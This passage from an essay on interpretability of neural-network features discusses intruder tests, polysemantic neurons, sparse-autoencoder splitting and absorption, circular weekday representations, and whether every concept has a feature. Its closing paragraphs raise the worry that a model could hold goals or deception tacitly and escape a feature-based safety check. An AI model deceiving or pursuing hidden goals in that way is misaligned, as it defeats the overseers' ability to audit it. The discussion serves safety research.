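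People can pass the intruder test without working out what the feature stands for, because they only need to notice which example doesn't belong, as in Colin and colleagues' control experiment. Suppose the marked words are "coffee", "espresso", "coffin" and "coffee", and the intruder has "the" marked. Almost anyone will choose "the", including people who think the feature stands for coffee, which wouldn't explain "coffin". Passing therefore shows only that the examples have something recognisable in common.

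Even so, the proposal separates the question of whether people can follow a pattern from whether they have a short phrase for it, which labelling tests combine. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's puzzles improved at some of its concepts without having names for them. If people can sort a feature's examples reliably but every label scores badly, the problem may be the labels or the vocabulary, and a new word might fix it.

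A missing name is weak evidence that a concept is alien to people. Features whose examples people can't sort even after practice are more likely to represent alien concepts, though some may just respond to several unrelated things.

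## Features that fit no single concept

A feature can also score badly on every label because no single concept fits it. It may respond to several unrelated things or cover only part of a concept, and some concepts lie along a curve that a single feature could not represent. All three occur in real networks, so a single feature may be the wrong thing to compare with a concept.

### Several concepts in one feature

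Researchers call a feature *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Most labelling methods produce one label for either kind of feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that produces five labels per feature. It takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activity, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster.

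OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. PRISM also measures how similar a feature's five labels are and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity.

To test the labels, the researchers generated text about each labelled concept and used AUROC to measure how well the feature's activity separated this text from ordinary text.

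| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five labels | 0.85 |
| Average of PRISM's five labels | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 |
| Best of five labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 |
| Average of five labels taken from other neurons | 0.52 |

The gap between 0.85 and 0.64 exaggerates PRISM's advantage, because the best of five labels often scores well by chance. The best of five wrong labels scored 0.65, so PRISM's best label beat that level by 0.20, while OpenAI's label beat the average wrong label by 0.12. For SAE features, PRISM's best label averaged only 0.57 and 0.54 on two sets of SAEs, no better than a rival method's 0.57 and 0.58. PRISM also makes five clusters for every feature, however many concepts the feature responds to.

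Graded sharing doesn't handle polysemantic features well. Suppose a feature is active on every mention of coffee and on equally many mentions of tax law. Its IoU with "coffee" is 0.5, the same as for the feature that was active on coffee and other hot drinks. To tell the two apart, someone using overlap would also have to measure how similar each feature's other uses are to coffee, as PRISM's comparison of labels roughly does.

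The network probably has no use for the concept "coffee or tax law", although people can understand it and a believer in exact sharing could say that the feature matches it perfectly. If the feature is a neuron and the superposition hypothesis is right, the neuron belongs to several overlapping directions, and later layers can use other neurons to tell coffee from tax law. In that case, the neuron doesn't stand for a concept on its own, just as the letter "c" doesn't in "coffee" and "cat".

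### Splitting and dictionary size

Researchers hoped that SAEs would replace polysemantic neurons with features that each stand for one thing. But the features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features in a larger SAE replace one broad feature from a smaller one, and this happens often. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. No feature remains for punctuation in general, even though that may be the category the model uses.

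Suppose half the punctuation marks in a text are commas. The small SAE's punctuation feature could have an IoU of 1 with "punctuation", while the best single match in the large SAE, the comma feature, has an IoU of 0.5. The language model is the same in both cases, so the lower score can't mean that the model shares the concept of punctuation any less.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find a *canonical* set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a new feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carries information that was missing, but if it makes the reconstruction worse, the SAE already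 had that information and now counts it twice.

Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, so small SAEs are incomplete. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Large dictionaries combine concepts as well as split them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. If each of the nine combinations has its own feature, a blue square activates only one. SAE training favours few active features at once, so a large SAE may learn the nine combinations even though they add no information.

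To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, but this wasn't a hard test because the other four options were random features. The parts also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein feature could be something other than a sum of these parts.

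Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. This fits Brigandt's moderate holism, in which how finely to divide concepts depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A believer in exact sharing can also accept this conclusion by saying that a model may have both the concept of punctuation and the concept of a comma, and that each SAE shows only one of them. But they must then give up the idea that an SAE's dictionary lists the model's concepts.

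### Absorption

Splitting can leave a set of features that are each easy to understand. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". This kind of split is harmless and sometimes useful. They also found a more troublesome kind, in which a general feature remains but fails to activate on some examples it would be expected to cover.

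One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Another feature, active on variants of "short", took its place. This second feature pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the first feature did, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the first feature typically was on the words that activated it. It therefore contributed about the same amount in that direction.

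Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by removing features. Removing the "short" feature weakened the model's preference for "S" as the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Once they had taken away the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. They call this *feature absorption* because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

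SAE training encourages absorption even when the model represents everything neatly. Write *s* for the direction that stands for "starts with S" and *w* for whatever else the model represents about "short". The activation on "short" is then *s* + *w*, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| | General feature | Specific feature | Active on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | *s* | *w* | Both |
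| With absorption | *s* | *s* + *w* | Only the specific feature |

Both ways are perfectly accurate, but absorption uses one active feature instead of two. It also lowers the penalty in SAEs that penalise total activity instead of the number of active features. If *s* and *w* are perpendicular and every dictionary direction has length 1, total activity falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

This only works because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data containing four known features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could only occur together with the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature into it. The SAE's version of the common feature still had perfect precision, but it was active in only 20 of every 25 cases where the common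 feature was present, a recall of 80%.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption by calculating how much of the information about a letter comes from other features.

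Sparsity can also push the other way, so that the specific features disappear into the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. Suppose *k* related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present at once, and each differs from a shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. If each active feature costs λ, separate features cost *k*λ with no error. A single fruit feature costs λ plus an error of *k*α². The single feature is therefore cheaper when

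λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With two concepts the threshold is 2α², and with ten it is about 1.11α², so larger families merge at a lower penalty. In tests on artificial data, the formula predicted the actual threshold to within 15% in all 30 settings.

Because of absorption, a feature's recall is a poor measure of how far a network shares a concept with people. The "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", but the network still represents that "short" starts with S, so the gap comes from the SAE. Treating sharing as exact rather than graded doesn't solve this if the feature is still taken to be the network's concept. That concept would be something like "starts with S, but isn't 'short'", which neither people nor the network seem to use.

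### Concepts on a curve

The cases so far could all be faults in how researchers divide up a network's activity, but some concepts may not correspond to a single direction even in the network itself. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months.

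If Monday is day 0, then day *n* is at the point

(cos(2π*n*/7), sin(2π*n*/7))

A single direction gives only one number per day. The direction pointing at Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. This number measures closeness to Monday, but you need a second direction to distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

Many concepts need two numbers but not a new kind of feature. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature *irreducible* only if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and dog breeds into parts that never occur together, but the circle of days splits in neither way. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers also measure how reducible a feature is, and they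 admit that this degree may be subjective.

They found the circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th, and 15th for irreducibility. They found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether that is because few exist.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. When they moved the model's activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer's activation. So the circle carries most of the information the model uses about the starting day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but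 it answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate reliably with them.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little evidence that the circle of days represents continuous time. Engels and colleagues had suggested that it does, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's guess about the hour of a train by less than 0.02 hours, while equally large steps in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

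Prompts that express uncertainty about the day also don't produce activations in the gaps between days on the circle. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues steered at constant speed around the circle in an early layer, the model's later activity changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a real state, and that days of the week are a discrete concept. A continuous concept like colour might behave differently.

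If they are right, the weekdays suit exact sharing surprisingly well. The network's own behaviour separates Tuesday from Wednesday, so a researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold. The closeness of the days to one another and the model's confidence in the day both vary by degree, but neither is a degree of sharing the concept of Tuesday.

### One feature, a group or a region

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curved concept. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve, while in *tiling*, each feature covers one stretch of it. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found a messier mixture, which they call *dilution*, with many overlapping and partly redundant features. When the concept was calendar years, for example, some features were active for years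 ending in the same digit, while others carried information about the decade.

They argue that a single feature gives only a narrow view of such a concept, and that researchers should interpret groups of features. Interpreting groups would also deal with several of the earlier problems. The comma, full-stop and question-mark features together match "punctuation", and the "short" feature fills the gap that the "starts with S" feature has at the word "short". SAEs trained on the same activations may share so few features partly because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into stretches.

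But matching concepts to groups of features makes chance matches easy to find. An SAE with 16,000 features has nearly nine billion billion groups of five, and some of them will match almost any concept on a given sample. Flexible maps between networks have the same problem. Chanin and colleagues limit chance matches by adding features to a classifier one at a time and counting a further feature as part of the group only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Their method still starts from examples of a human concept, so it can't show that the network treats the group as a unit.

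Bhalla and colleagues group features without using labels. They look for features that tend to be active together, or tend not to be, after allowing for how often each is active. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues also tested grouping by similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, and found that it worked poorly. They describe their method as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

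For some concepts, a region of the activation space is a better unit than a group of features. The concept of a weekday corresponds to the whole circle that the days form in that space, and "Tuesday" to the region around one point on it, however many SAE features cover that region. This is close to Churchland's idea that concepts are regions in a space, and it allows both binary and graded matching. Two parties could share the concept of blue to a degree if their regions for it overlapped but had different boundaries. Nobody yet has a reliable way to find such regions without starting from a human concept or a set of features, so in practice the best choice is probably the smallest unit that lets researchers predict both what activates it and what changing it does.

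### Whether every concept has a feature

Some of a network's concepts may have no feature, group or region to match. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent many things as directions, which Smith thinks the evidence supports well. The strong claim is that networks represent *everything* they compute with as directions. If the strong claim were true and every direction had a simple meaning, a complete catalogue of features would fully describe the model, and researchers could check its safety by going through the list.

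Smith objects that it isn't clear what counts as a simple concept, since "dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds. Smith also argues that a network might contain something like the counter in a computer program, which records how many times a step has run. Someone who knew the program would understand the counter easily, but it might not correspond to anything in the input or output, so no label based on example texts would fit.

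The most important objection is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can know something *tacitly*, through how it is disposed to behave, without storing it anywhere. A chess player might picture the board without separately representing the rule for moving knights. Similarly, AlphaZero may prefer one move because it had a better expected result after a long search. The preference is real, but the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere in the system. Smith worries that goals and deception could also be tacit, so that a model could pursue a goal without having a feature for it.

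One reply is to widen the definition of a feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes an essay by the researcher Chris Olah on multidimensional features, and Smith acknowledges that Olah's view of linear representation covers more than single directions. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies within a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space. Under this definition, the circles are not counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. Smith answers that a vaguer definition can always rescue the hypothesis. This objection is fair if the definition keeps changing, but the claim that features occupy a small number of dimensions is still testable, because a mechanism that didn't fit it would count against it.

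A better reply is that features have already explained some model behavior. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) cites causal explanations, built from linear features, of how language models write poems and answer simple questions. The chess example is also a weaker objection than it seems, because AlphaZero's search happens largely outside its network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search inside a language model. Even in AlphaZero, the directions that Schut and colleagues found suggest that the network's activations contain traces of some of the reasons behind the search's choices.

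This reply makes it plausible that many important concepts have features, but it can't show that all of them do, which is the conclusion Smith mainly argues against. Finding a feature that tracks and affects deception is good evidence that the model represents deception, but searching a catalogue of millions of features without finding one is much weaker evidence that the model can't deceive.
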